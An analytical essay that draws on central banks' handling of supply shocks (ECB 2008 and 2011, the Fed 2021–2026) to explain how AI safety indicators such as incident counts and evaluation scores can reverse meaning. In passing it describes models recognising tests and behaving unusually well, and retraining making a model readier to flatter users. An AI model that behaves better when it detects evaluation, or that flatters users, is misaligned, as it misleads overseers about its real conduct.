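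It matters a good deal whether a central bank targets the growth of nominal income or its level. Nominal income in the euro area grew by a little under 3 percent in 2011, which was somewhat low but not alarming. However, it was only about 2 percent higher than in 2008, whereas three years of 4 percent growth would have raised it by 12 percent. An official with a level target would therefore have had a strong reason to loosen monetary policy.

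Central Bank News (2011) reported that in early August the ECB noted slower growth and announced that it would start buying government bonds again. In November and December it reversed both rate rises, and the euro area stayed in recession until early 2013. Two quarter-point rises cannot explain much of that recession, which was due far more to the government debt crisis. The bank also had reason to worry about prices, since inflation averaged 2.5 percent in 2012, above the top of its staff's projected range. Still, the ECB had twice correctly identified a supply shock, tightened policy in case it spread, and had to reverse itself within months.

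### 2021 to 2023: the opposite mistake

In August 2020 the Federal Reserve adopted a new strategy of letting inflation run moderately above 2 percent for a time after a period below it. As Beckworth and Horan (2022) describe in *The Fate of FAIT*, the bank promised to keep policy loose until inflation passed 2 percent and looked likely to stay above it for some time. Inflation rose well above 2 percent in March 2021. But the pandemic had disrupted supply chains, and the bank could not tell how much of the inflation came from demand and how much from shortages that would pass. It did not raise interest rates until March 2022.

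Nominal income grew by more than 10 percent in 2021 and more than 9 percent in 2022. Part of the 2021 growth was recovery from the fall in 2020, so the level is again more useful than the growth rate. By the last quarter of 2021, nominal income was at least 10 percent higher than two years before, while growth of 4 percent a year would have added about 8 percent. Real output was also above its pre-pandemic level, and Americans were buying far more goods than in 2019, when a failure of supply alone should have left them buying fewer.

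Beckworth and Horan, who favour policy rules based on nominal income, calculate that the Federal Reserve would have tightened by the middle of 2021 under such a rule. Their date relies on forecasts of nominal income as well as published figures. An official who waited for published nominal income to cross its old path would have acted around the end of January 2022, when the first estimate for the fourth quarter came out, only about six weeks before the Federal Reserve raised interest rates.

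Adam Shapiro, an economist at the San Francisco Fed, estimated in June 2022 that supply accounted for about half of the rise in inflation above its pre-pandemic level and demand for about a third. He could not classify the rest. The officials who blamed supply had identified the largest cause, but they mistakenly treated it as the only one, and the part due to demand was too large to wait out.

US consumer price inflation peaked at 9.1 percent in June 2022. The Federal Reserve raised its interest rate from near zero to more than 5 percent in sixteen months, and inflation fell to about 3 percent by mid-2023 with unemployment still below 4 percent. Bringing down demand-driven inflation usually causes more job losses than that. This suggests that recovering supply caused part of the fall, and that the people who had called the inflation temporary were partly right. The ECB, which faced a larger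 energy shock, waited until July 2022 to raise rates, and euro area inflation passed 10 percent that autumn.

### 2026: the Iran war

War between the United States and Iran disrupted shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about 20 million barrels of oil a day in 2024. *The Fed's decision to hold interest rates steady* (Pringle, 2026) reports that US consumer prices in September were 3.7 percent higher than a year earlier, and gasoline was up 34.2 percent. *ECB Holds Rates as Lagarde Warns Fiscal Uncertainty May Curb Consumption* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports euro area inflation of 3.8 percent that month, with energy up 18.9 percent.

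On a rough calculation, inflation that oil did not directly explain seems to have been higher in the United States than in the euro area. Energy is about a tenth of what euro area households buy and added nearly 2 points to inflation, while other prices rose by a little over 2 percent. Gasoline is about 3 percent of the US index and added about 1 point, while other prices rose by nearly 3 percent. Some of that 3 percent also came from energy, since fuel costs feed into air fares and freight.

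The Federal Reserve voted unanimously in September to raise its rate by a quarter of a point, to stop the shock from spreading to other prices. In October it held the rate at 3.75 to 4 percent, though two members dissented because they wanted another rise. *Fed Holds Rates Steady Despite Elevated Inflation* (Rainey, 2026) quotes the October statement, which described economic activity as "expanding at a strong pace" and domestic spending as resilient. If that meant real growth of about 2.5 percent, and prices of domestic output were rising by 3 percent, nominal income was growing by about 5.5 percent. An official aiming for nominal income growth of 4 or 4.5 percent would have tightened policy.

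Prices and output were both rising quickly, which is the usual sign of a demand surge. But the Federal Reserve's chairman, Kevin Warsh, argued that productivity was improving, so the economy could grow faster without adding to inflation. He said most of his colleagues did not think the economy was overheating. On that view, the country had two supply shocks at once, a bad one in oil that raised prices and a good one in productivity that raised output. Together they would look just like a demand surge in the national totals, so economists could not tell from the totals alone which explanation was right.

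In November the evidence shifted towards the dissenters' view. After another high inflation report, policymakers were debating whether to raise the rate by a quarter or half a point in December (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Hot US inflation report seals Federal Reserve rate increase*). By the end of November they saw inflation broadening (Fitzgerald, *US Fed enters quiet period as policymakers see inflation broadening*).

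The ECB had raised rates to 2.5% in September, its second increase in three months (Euronews, *ECB raises rates to 2.5% as energy costs bite*, 2026), and then held them there in October (Euronews, *ECB holds rates at 2.5%*, 2026). As in 2008 and 2011, it tightened during an energy shock. This time it started from a lower rate than in 2008, and its policymakers remembered waiting too long in 2022.

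### The inflation targeters' reply

Defenders of inflation targeting say that nobody uses the strict target that performs so badly in the model comparisons. Under the flexible version, the central bank aims to return inflation to 2 percent over the medium term, usually two or three years.

That freedom matters because the inflation caused by a supply shock can fade on its own. Suppose energy is a tenth of consumer spending and its price jumps by 10 percent and stays there. Inflation is 1 point higher for twelve months, then returns to its old rate as the jump drops out of the annual comparison. Higher interest rates take a year or more to have their main effect on prices, so a bank that reacted would push inflation down after the shock had faded. Economists call waiting instead "looking through" the shock. A permanent price-level target would rule this out, because the bank would have to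 tighten until it had reversed the jump. Beckworth and Horan note that Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve in 2008, gave this as a key reason for proposing a temporary price-level target instead. It would apply only when interest rates were stuck near zero, and the bank would follow a flexible inflation target the rest of the time.

Many inflation targeters also watch core inflation, which leaves out food and energy or trims the most extreme price changes. Core inflation in the euro area was below 2 percent in June 2008 and throughout the first half of 2011, so a bank guided by it would have avoided all three of the ECB's ill-timed rate rises. But core inflation sorts prices by product, not by cause. In 2021 a shortage of computer chips held back car production, and the price of used cars in the United States rose by about 45 percent in a year. Used cars are part of core inflation,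 so this supply shock raised it. Strong demand also justified high core inflation at the time, but the measure could not show how much of the rise was due to demand.

The approach depends on expectations staying anchored, meaning that people still believe inflation will return to the target. If workers and firms start to expect 4 percent, they will set wages and prices to match, and a temporary shock becomes a lasting one. The Bank of Finland Bulletin's *Recent supply disruptions in the energy market* (2026) examined daily financial prices from 2024 to 2026 and found that disruptions to oil and refined fuels had raised medium-term inflation expectations in the euro area, though only modestly given the size of the disruptions. This is encouraging for inflation targeters, but the ECB raised interest rates twice during the period, so expectations may have stayed low because investors thought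 it would not look through the shock.

In *Monetary Policy in a Volatile World*, Booth, Kryvtsov and colleagues (2026) at the Bank of Canada used their forecasting model to test how well a central bank can do if it never learns what kind of shock it faces. The simulated bank followed a fixed rule that responds to inflation and output without distinguishing causes. They ran the model 5,000 times, for 101 quarters each, with supply shocks of three sizes. The sizes match Canadian experience from 1995 to 2019, from 2022 to mid-2025, and from 2020 to mid-2025. The last period includes the worst of the pandemic.

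| Typical size of supply shocks | Quarters with core inflation above 3% | Quarters in recession |
|---|---|---|
| As in 1995–2019 | 3.8% | 13.9% |
| 1.4 times as large | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| 2.2 times as large | 20.4% | 21.2% |

They then varied how aggressively the rule responded to inflation. With supply shocks of the old size, a more aggressive response reduced both high inflation and recessions, because demand shocks dominated and the two goals rarely conflicted. With moderately larger supply shocks, it still reduced inflation but hardly changed the risk of recession. With the largest, it reduced inflation but led to more recessions. A rule that ignores the causes of inflation is therefore adequate when supply shocks are small but harmful when they are large, so a bank's good record during small shocks is weak evidence that it will do well during large ones.

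Large supply shocks are also riskier to look through. Episodes of core inflation above 3 percent lasted 3.4 quarters on average with shocks of the old size and 5.5 quarters with the largest. Booth and colleagues find that policy should be much tighter than under the historical rule if inflation expectations also become unanchored or firms pass on costs more readily than usual. They conclude that central banks need better information about supply, such as detailed data on prices along the supply chain.

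### Splitting inflation by cause

Shapiro's estimate for 2022 came from one of two recent methods for dividing inflation between supply and demand. Both rely on the rule of thumb from the worked example, that demand moves prices and quantities in the same direction and supply moves them in opposite directions.

Shapiro separates demand-driven from supply-driven inflation category by category. US statisticians record prices and quantities for more than a hundred categories of consumer spending. Shapiro uses a statistical model to predict each category's price and quantity each month from their recent history, then compares the predictions with the actual figures. If restaurant meals cost more than predicted and people also bought more of them than predicted, he classes that month's price increase as demand-driven. If beef cost more than predicted and people bought less of it than predicted,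 he classes the increase as supply-driven. If either the price or the quantity is close to its prediction, he leaves the category unclassified for that month. He then adds up the categories, weighted by household spending, to get the demand-driven and supply-driven parts of total inflation.

The method is transparent, but it gives each category only one label a month. Suppose government payments raise demand for cars enough to increase sales by 3 percent, while a chip shortage cuts supply enough to reduce them by 4 percent, so sales fall by 1 percent. Both push up the price, but the method attributes the entire increase to supply. It can also confuse a change in tastes with a change in total spending. When people stop going to restaurants and buy furniture instead, the method records a surge in demand for furniture even if households spend no more overall.

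Sandra Eickmeier and Boris Hofmann instead extract the movements common to a large set of price and activity measures. They then look for a demand factor that pushes inflation and activity in the same direction and a supply factor that pushes them in opposite directions. Both factors can operate at once, and a shift in spending from restaurants to furniture largely cancels out. But this method relies more heavily on the statistical model, and two opposite supply shocks of the kind Warsh described would still be hard to recognise.

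### Responding to each part separately

If a central bank can split inflation, it can respond strongly to one part and weakly to the other. Hofmann, Manea and Mojon (2024), in *Targeted Taylor rules*, a paper they revised in 2025, asked whether the Federal Reserve already does. An ordinary Taylor rule has a single coefficient for inflation. They gave it two:

interest rate = normal rate + a × demand-driven inflation + b × supply-driven inflation + a response to output

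Using the two published splits of US inflation, they estimated that a has been around 4 and b slightly above 1 since Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve in 1979. The pattern held under different chairmen. Taken literally, the Federal Reserve raises its interest rate by about 4 points for each extra point of demand-driven inflation and by about 1 point for each extra point of supply-driven inflation. When the interest rate rises by only as much as inflation, the real cost of borrowing hardly changes, so the estimates imply that the Federal Reserve has fought demand-driven inflation hard and roughly kept pace with supply-driven inflation.

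The published splits use statistical methods that did not exist for most of that period, so policymakers must have inferred the causes in some other way. Hofmann and colleagues point to business surveys, the bank's regional contacts and knowledge of particular events such as tax cuts or oil embargoes. They had a language model assess the causes of inflation from transcripts of past meetings, and the correlation between its assessments and the later estimates was highly statistically significant. Such a correlation is not an accident, but it can still be weak. The bank's hesitation in 2021 also shows that it can be very unsure of the cause when the answer matters most.

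They next put the split rule into a New Keynesian model with sticky prices and wages, the same type that Garín and colleagues used. The best version responded very strongly to demand-driven inflation and only weakly to supply-driven inflation. It left households better off than the best ordinary rule, whatever the relative size of the two kinds of shock. Under this version, inflation moved mostly with supply shocks, and output was steadier. The result assumes that long-run expectations stay anchored. If they could become unanchored once inflation passed some limit, Hofmann and colleagues expect that the best response to supply-driven inflation would be stronger and the split rule's advantage smaller.

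The advantage also shrinks if the bank measures the split badly. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the bank would like to respond with coefficients of 4 and 1, and demand and supply cause equal amounts of variation in inflation. It observes total inflation exactly but sees the difference between the two parts only with error. The sensible course is to discount the measured difference in proportion to its unreliability, which gives these responses:

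| Quality of the measured split | Response to measured demand-driven inflation | Response to measured supply-driven inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 4 | 1 |
| Half signal, half noise | 3.25 | 1.75 |
| All noise | 2.5 | 2.5 |

In the last row, the bank returns to an ordinary rule with one coefficient. Hofmann and colleagues find the same convergence in their full model. The split rule remains better as long as the measurement error is not excessively large, and as the error grows, its best coefficients and welfare losses approach those of the best ordinary rule. So a bank that knows how unreliable its split is can use it with little risk. The risk is greater for a bank that trusts a poor split and keeps using coefficients of 4 and 1.

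### Estimating slack directly

A central bank could estimate the hidden condition directly, without first identifying the type of shock. In monetary policy, this condition is the output gap, the difference between actual and potential output. Potential output in these models means what the economy would produce if all prices and wages adjusted freely. A bank that knew the gap would not be misled by an oil shock.

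Holding the output gap at zero beats targeting nominal income only if the bank estimates potential output accurately enough. Garín and colleagues found that, in their larger model, nominal income became the better target once the noise in the bank's estimate exceeded about a third of the volatility of potential output. For example, if potential output typically strays 3 percent from its trend, targeting nominal income is better once the bank's typical error exceeds about 1 percent.

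The output gap is hard to measure in real time. In 2002 the economists Athanasios Orphanides and Simon van Norden compared estimates of the US output gap made at the time with later estimates for the same quarters, and found that the revisions were about as large as the gap. The errors also tend to persist. In the 1970s, the Federal Reserve kept overestimating what the economy could produce after productivity growth had slowed. Garín and colleagues also modelled a central bank that notices changes in potential output only gradually. In their model, if the bank is slow enough, targeting the gap does significantly more damage than targeting nominal income.

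In their model, a policy that responds only to the gap also fails to determine a single path for inflation when inflation averages more than about 0.2 percent a year, which is below the target of nearly every central bank. Several paths are then possible, and a change in people's expectations can move the economy from one to another. Nominal income targeting avoids this problem because it fixes the price level in the long run.

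### Late and revised figures

Nominal income is useful because statisticians can measure it, but the figures arrive late. The first US estimate appears about four weeks after a quarter ends, whereas consumer prices come out monthly, within about two weeks. At a meeting in mid-September, an official can see inflation for August, but the latest figure for nominal income covers April to June as a whole.

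The figures also change after publication. Brookings reported a typical revision of more than a percentage point, and some of the largest corrections come at turning points in the economy. The first estimate for the last quarter of 2008, published in January 2009, showed US real output shrinking at an annual rate of 3.8 percent, but the current estimate is more than 8 percent. The consumer price index, by contrast, is close to final when it first appears.

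In the most extreme case, Ireland's statistics office estimated in March 2016 that real GDP had grown by 7.8 percent in 2015, then raised the figure to 26.3 percent in July. A few multinational companies had moved patents and other assets to their Irish subsidiaries, and the income from those assets now counted as Irish output. Nominal GDP rose by about a third, while consumer prices were flat and most Irish people noticed nothing unusual. Ireland uses the euro and doesn't set its own interest rate, but a central bank that took the GDP figure at face value would have concluded that the country was having the biggest boom in the developed world. The statistics office later introduced a modified measure of national income that removes much of the distortion.

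Central banks can use forecasts when data arrive late, as in the nominal income rule that Beckworth and Horan propose. But forecasts can be wrong. In July 2008, the ECB was forecasting moderate growth. Splitting inflation by cause doesn't avoid the data problem either, because it requires figures for quantities as well as prices, and statisticians revise the quantity figures.

### Three strategies

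Economists have developed three ways of dealing with an indicator whose meaning reverses under a supply shock. One is to combine quantities, as nominal income does by multiplying prices by output. A supply shock pushes prices and output in opposite directions, so its effects on nominal income largely cancel out and officials do not need to identify the shock. This works only if it makes sense to combine the quantities and they offset each other roughly one for one. Officials also still have to notice when the normal growth rate of the combined measure has changed.

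Another approach is to split the indicator by cause and respond to each part differently. This needs a second measurement, such as quantities sold, that reacts differently to the two kinds of shock. This approach preserves the most information, but it can fail when both kinds of shock occur at the same time.

The third approach is to estimate the hidden condition directly, as central banks do with the output gap. This is the best of the three when the estimate is good, but a poor estimate can be worse than a crude total.

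All three measures would have favoured leaving ECB interest rates unchanged in April 2011, because nominal income was far below its old path, inflation came largely from commodities, and unemployment of about 10 percent indicated plenty of slack. The decision was harder in the United States in the summer of 2021. Nominal income was close to its old path and rising fast, which was a reason to tighten soon. Splitting inflation by cause would have shown both supply and demand at work, but Shapiro had not yet published his split. Unemployment was 5.9 percent in June, against 3.5 percent before the pandemic, so an official who judged slack by the job market would have kept policy loose, as the Federal Reserve did.

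## How can any indicator be tested for this failure?

Central banks learned from experience which shocks reverse the meaning of inflation. Most AI indicators are only a few years old, so the people who rely on them need to look for this fault in advance, which they can do with a little algebra.

Let x be the reading and h the harm it stands for, both measured as departures from normal. Several shocks, e₁, e₂ and so on, move them, and each shock has a fixed effect on each:

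x = a₁e₁ + a₂e₂ + …

h = b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ + …

So a₁ is how far the reading moves when the first shock rises by one unit, and b₁ is how far harm moves. Assume that the shocks are uncorrelated and average zero, and let v₁, v₂ and so on be their variances, which measure how large they typically are. Someone who sees only x, and wants the best straight-line guess of h, should multiply x by the covariance of x and h divided by the variance of x. Because the shocks are uncorrelated, the cross terms average out, which leaves:

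slope = (a₁b₁v₁ + a₂b₂v₂ + …) / (a₁²v₁ + a₂²v₂ + …)

Suppose there are only two shocks. A matching shock raises the reading and the harm by one unit each, as a demand surge raises both inflation and overheating. An opposing shock raises the reading by one unit but lowers the harm by one, as an oil shortage does. If the matching shock has a variance of 9 and the opposing shock a variance of 1, the slope is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1), or +0.8. If the variances are swapped, the slope is −0.8, even though each shock has the same effects as before.

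An analyst who checked this indicator while matching shocks dominated would have found a correlation of 0.8 and considered the indicator well validated. Once opposing shocks take over, guesses that use the old slope have an average squared error of 29.2, compared with 10 for guesses that ignore the indicator and 3.6 for guesses that use the correct slope. An analyst who pooled equal amounts of data from both periods would find no correlation, and might throw away an indicator that was informative in each period.

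The slope is a weighted average of the ratios b/a for each shock, with weights a²v, so it can change sign only if some ratios are positive and others negative. To test an indicator, one can list the shocks that could move it and work out whether each moves the reading and the harm in the same direction. If every shock does, a change in the mix of shocks can make the indicator stronger or weaker but cannot reverse it. If even one shock moves them in opposite directions, the indicator can reverse, and it matters how large that shock could become. The test requires only the signs of the coefficients, which people can often work out even when they can't measure the sizes.

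Two special cases do less damage. A shock that moves only the reading increases the denominator of the slope but not the numerator, so it causes false alarms and weakens the signal without reversing it. With a variance of 10, such a shock would cut the slope in the example from 0.8 to 0.4. A shock that moves only the harm leaves the slope unchanged, but the indicator gives no warning of the change in harm.

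Machine learning researchers have met the same problem. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models' accuracy on familiar data, drawn from the same source as their training examples, with their accuracy on data from new sources. The two were strongly correlated across a wide range of models and datasets, which suggested that a developer could pick the best model for new conditions by testing on familiar data. But *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) found that on a set of tissue images, the models that did better on familiar data sometimes did worse on new data. It also found inverse correlations, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets.

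Their explanation fits the algebra. A model that learns to recognise an object's shape improves on both kinds of data. A model that relies on the background gains accuracy where the background is associated with the object and loses it where that association is reversed. The correlation across a group of models therefore depends on how those models differ. When Teney and colleagues pooled their models and kept only those trained for the same length of time, the inverse pattern disappeared. They argue that earlier researchers missed the pattern because they compared too narrow a range of models.

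### One reading and two shocks

Suppose the reading in the example is 4. If the matching shock is 4 and the opposing shock is 0, harm is 4. If the shocks are 3 and 1, harm is 2. If they are 1 and 3, harm is −2, and if they are 0 and 4, it is −4. Even a perfectly accurate reading can't determine harm, because it gives only one equation for two unknowns. The slope gives the best guess only for someone who already knows the variances.

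A second reading can settle it. Let y = e₁ + 3e₂, which responds three times as strongly to the opposing shock as to the matching one. If x is 4 and y is 6, the shocks must be 3 and 1, and harm is 2. If x is 4 and y is 10, the shocks are 1 and 3, and harm is −2. The second reading only has to respond to the two shocks in different proportions from the first, and does not have to move in the opposite direction.

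However, the proportions should differ substantially. If y = e₁ + 1.1e₂, the two readings are nearly the same, and the estimate of harm depends on the small difference between them. An error of 0.1 in y then changes that estimate by 2. Adding more indicators helps little if they all respond to the same things in the same way.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general version of this result. Even a developer with complete knowledge of the old data and the new inputs cannot work out how accurate a model is on the new data without either knowing the right answers or assuming something about what has changed. The proof includes a case in which the same observations fit two different error rates.

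In a simplified case, a filter flags 90 percent of abusive requests and, wrongly, 40 percent of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 requests, half of them abusive, it flags 650 and classifies 750 correctly, so its accuracy is 75 percent. Later it flags 800 out of 1,000, and the developer can't tell from that count whether accuracy has risen or fallen. The number of abusive requests may have risen to 800, in which case the filter flags 720 of those and 80 of the harmless ones, and its accuracy has risen to 84 percent. Or something in the news may have led all sorts of people to use words that trigger the filter. If flagged and unflagged requests are each abusive as often as before, about 69 and 14 percent of the time, its accuracy has fallen to 72.5 percent.

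Good estimates may still be possible in ordinary cases, even though they are impossible in general. Garg and colleagues also proposed a method that uses the model's confidence in its answers. It was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods across a variety of real and artificial changes, but they point out that it too must fail for some kinds of change.

Assuming the wrong kind of shift can lead to large errors in estimates of a model's performance. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music service. The records may show less listening because customers are listening less, and so are more likely to leave, or because a data fault has replaced some customers' activity with zeros, although the customers themselves have not changed. The researchers simulated each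 cause separately and both together, then estimated the model's performance with two standard methods. One method assumes that the customers have changed, and the other assumes that the records have. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

| What really happened | Assume no change in performance | Assume customers changed | Assume records changed |
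|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records lost activity | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well when its assumption was correct. When its assumption was wrong, it did worse than a baseline that assumed the model was performing as before. When both causes were at work, neither method beat that baseline. Leest and colleagues suggest taking a second reading from the data system itself, such as a record of whether each customer's activity was matched to an account. Such checks cover only the parts of the system that engineers have thought to monitor.

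Another remedy is to measure harm directly in a small sample. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a model's guesses about a large amount of data with a few correct answers. The method detected trouble sooner and more accurately than existing methods that use only the guesses or only the correct answers. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to have people read a random sample of conversations and judge whether each did harm.

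### The shocks that matter for AI

Six kinds of shock can move incident counts, evaluation scores and refusal rates.

| Shock | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of use | How much people use AI | A phone maker builds a chatbot into every handset |
| Traffic mix | The proportions of different kinds of request | Term begins, and students ask for help with chemistry |
| Capability | What a model can do | A new version can find flaws in software that the old one missed |
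| Propensity | What a model tends to do | Retraining makes a model readier to flatter its users |
| Evaluation awareness | How readily a model recognises a test | A model picks up the stilted wording of test questions |
| Detection or reporting | How many harmful events people notice and record | A tracker begins to search Korean newspapers |

Telling all six shocks apart would take at least six good readings that respond to them in different proportions, and nobody has that many. But an official only needs to know the harm, and for that a combination of readings that responds to each shock as the harm does is enough. For example, dividing incidents by use removes the effect of volume from the count but leaves the other five shocks mixed together.

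The formula also assumed that the shocks were uncorrelated, but in AI they are often correlated. When a developer releases a new model, capability, propensity and awareness of tests may all change on the same day, and the volume of use may jump as people try it. An analyst can treat the release as a single shock with a combined effect on the reading and the harm. But the next release may combine these changes in different proportions, so its effect may have a different sign.

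### When people act on the number

The economist Charles Goodhart proposed Goodhart's law in 1975 while writing about British monetary policy. In its popular form, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the original version, in which any pattern found in past data is liable to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

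"Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" describes four ways a measure can stop tracking what it stands for. Choosing whatever scores highest also selects for errors that happen to raise the score. Pushing a measure to extremes can break the old relationship, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. Someone may change the measure without changing what it stands for, like a teacher who alters the grades. Other people may also exploit the measure, as in the story that colonial officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras for the reward.

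All four require somebody to select or act on the basis of the measure, but sign reversal does not. If an analyst recorded the incident count every month and nobody used it, Goodhart's law could not affect it, but a change in the mix of shocks still could. The outcome may look the same, since *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that pursuing a measure too hard can harm the goal when the gap between them is prone to extreme values. The remedies differ, though. Keeping test questions secret or attaching less reward to the score may protect against Goodhart's law, but neither helps when the shocks have changed.

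Sumner, in *Goodhart's Law and NGDP targeting*, answers a reader who asks whether nominal GDP would lose its significance once the Federal Reserve targeted it. Sumner calls Goodhart's law a "humorous riff on the Lucas Critique", a more formal argument from 1976. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that the relationships in economic models depend on people's decisions, which change when policy changes. For example, on Lucas's figures, an investment tax credit that firms expect to come and go would raise investment about 4.5 times as much as one they believe to be permanent, because they hurry to use it. An economist who had measured only the response to permanent credits would badly underestimate the response to a temporary one.

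Another of Lucas's examples uses the slope formula. A seller sees the price of one product rise and can't tell whether customers want more of it, which would be a reason to produce more, or whether all prices are rising. Suppose the variance of the product's own price movements is 4 and the variance of the general price level is 1. The seller's best guess is that 4/(4 + 1), or 80 percent, of any unexpected price change reflects real demand for the product. If the government makes spending more erratic and the general variance rises to 16, the best guess drops to 20 percent, and sellers hardly respond. Economists would then see the link between prices and output fade because sellers have noticed the new mix and changed what they do. Sign reversal, by contrast, can mislead an observer even when nobody has noticed a change. Economists still dispute how many failed forecasts are due to the Lucas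 critique and how many to ordinary changes from outside.

Successful control can also hide a real relationship. Milton Friedman compared a central bank to a thermostat, and the economist Nick Rowe later popularized the analogy. The American Prospect quotes Rowe's version, in which a passenger who knows nothing about cars watches someone drive on a hilly road. The accelerator and the road both go up and down, but the speed barely changes. The passenger could easily conclude that neither the accelerator nor the hills affect the car's speed.

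Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a simple controller that keeps a quantity steady against random disturbances. Only the controller's action and the disturbance affect that quantity, yet its correlations with them were 0.002 and 0.043, which are indistinguishable from zero. The action and the disturbance correlated at −0.999 with each other, although the disturbance affects the action only through that quantity.

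Suppose a developer tightens its safeguards whenever attempts at misuse increase, and does it so well that harm stays constant. The number of attempts will then have no correlation with harm. An analyst who dropped this indicator as useless would remove the information the developer uses to keep harm constant. So before rejecting an indicator for a low correlation, the analyst should find out whether anyone has been using it to control the outcome. Kennaway notes that experiments can still reveal what causes what. The developer could vary the strength of a safeguard at random for low-risk requests and compare the results.

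### Where the comparison with central banking is weak

AI harm has no common unit like money in economics. Suppose an update to a model prevents a hundred faked photographs but allows one breach of a government network. If a breach counts as fifty photographs, harm has fallen, and if it counts as two hundred, harm has risen. The whole test depends on the sign of b, which can therefore depend on a value judgment. Officials can avoid some of the difficulty by tracking each kind of harm separately, but they still have to weigh the kinds against each other when deciding what to do.

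The harms that matter most may also be missing from the data. A variance describes ordinary ups and downs, and economists have dozens of recessions to study. If a certain kind of AI disaster had a one in a thousand chance of happening each month, a five-year record would have a 94 percent chance of containing none. An analyst can still reason about which way each shock moves the risk, but can't check the answer against past cases.

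Statistics offices collect their own data on prices and output and publish it on a fixed timetable, whether or not the news is good. But developers hold most of the figures on how people use AI, including the volume and mix of requests, and decide which to release. The test needs these figures as second readings. Without them, an outsider may be able to show that an incident count could have reversed, but not whether it has.

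A central bank also deals with one economy, while the same AI model can be part of thousands of products. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, imagine two medical services built on the same model. One passes on the model's first answer to a question about drugs, and the other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it answers. Testing the model alone could not reveal this difference. They also ran an experiment with three leading models and found that the same added instructions made one model's answers much easier for users to check but had no measurable effect on another's. So the coefficients in the formula may differ from product to product, and a gain in capability that reduces harm in one may increase it in another.

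Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested. A second test is then a poor source of a second reading, because a model that recognises both tests may behave unusually well on both. The two scores would move together, like the near copies in the earlier example, and their agreement would be falsely reassuring. A reading from live use is more likely to differ in the way this check requires.

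## What does a rising incident count show?

Incident counts come from live use, so a model cannot improve them by recognising a test. Their weakness is that they depend on three quantities at once:

reports = uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

In this example, all three change between one year and the next.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 100 million | 200 million |
| Harms per million uses | 2 | 1 |
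| Total harms | 200 | 200 |
| Share reported | 10% | 20% |
| Reports | 20 | 40 |
| Reports per million uses | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Reports double, although each use is half as dangerous as before and the total harm is the same. An official who judged the technology's safety only by the number of reports would wrongly conclude that it was becoming more dangerous.

Santoro calls the missing number of uses the denominator problem, but knowing that number is not enough to tell whether safety has changed. Reports per million uses are 0.2 in both years, so an official who divided by use would conclude that safety had not changed. However, this rate is harm per use multiplied by the share of harm reported. To separate the two, an analyst has to know the share reported or have good reason to think it has held steady.

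The incident count can rise while harm per use falls if wider use and better reporting coincide with a safety improvement. For instance, a developer might release a safer model that attracts many new users and open a form for reporting problems on the same day. Wider use and better reporting can't cause this reversal on their own, because neither changes harm per use.

The AI Incident Database's total rose by 55 percent between 2024 and 2025, which could reflect changes in how much people use AI, how much harm each use causes, or what share of harms the database records. According to figures collected in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025. Assuming straight-line growth between those dates, its average audience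 was about 2.6 times as large in 2025 as in 2024. If all AI use had grown that fast and the database had recorded a constant share of harms, harm per use would have fallen by about 40 percent. This is an illustration rather than an estimate, because the number of ChatGPT users is a poor guide to the use of systems that generate images, video or voices. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* attributes about half of reported incidents to such systems.

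### How the databases fill up

A harm passes through several filters before it enters a database. Someone has to notice it, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and tell somebody who will publish it. An editor or a program then has to find the report and decide that it fits the database's definition. Mengesha and colleagues list six such filters and point out that their biases multiply. If each filter lets 70 percent of cases through, about 12 percent reach the database. If each filter later lets 80 percent through, about 26 percent reach it, and the count more than doubles with no change in harm.

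The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers, most of whom come across an article and submit it. By the spring of 2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named people. The incident count can therefore change because a few contributors start using a better search tool or lose interest. Editors also keep adding cases to past years (Our World in Data, *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, 2026), so the latest year's total is provisional. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* lists a chart of the delay between each incident and the first report of it.

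In the OECD's automated monitor, a news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and everything else. The OECD warns that an article published more than four days after an event is likely to be recorded as a separate event, so a scandal that spends months in the courts can be counted several times. The OECD also replaced its older sorting software in November 2024 and began relabelling earlier entries. Unless that relabelling is complete, a comparison of 2024 with 2025 mixes two sorting methods.

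In early December 2026 the OECD listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards. That figure is well above the number of harms listed, because hazards made up 37 percent of the total when Mengesha and colleagues checked it earlier in the year. The entries dated 1 December include a forecast that AI could make asset prices collapse and a plan to put a data centre into orbit. The breach of Canadian government networks appears twice that day, once by itself and once combined with a British test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network.

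The OECD's other measure, incidents as a share of AI news, adjusts for the amount of news coverage but not for how much AI is used. When newspapers publish many more stories about AI companies' stock prices, the measure falls even though no system has become safer.

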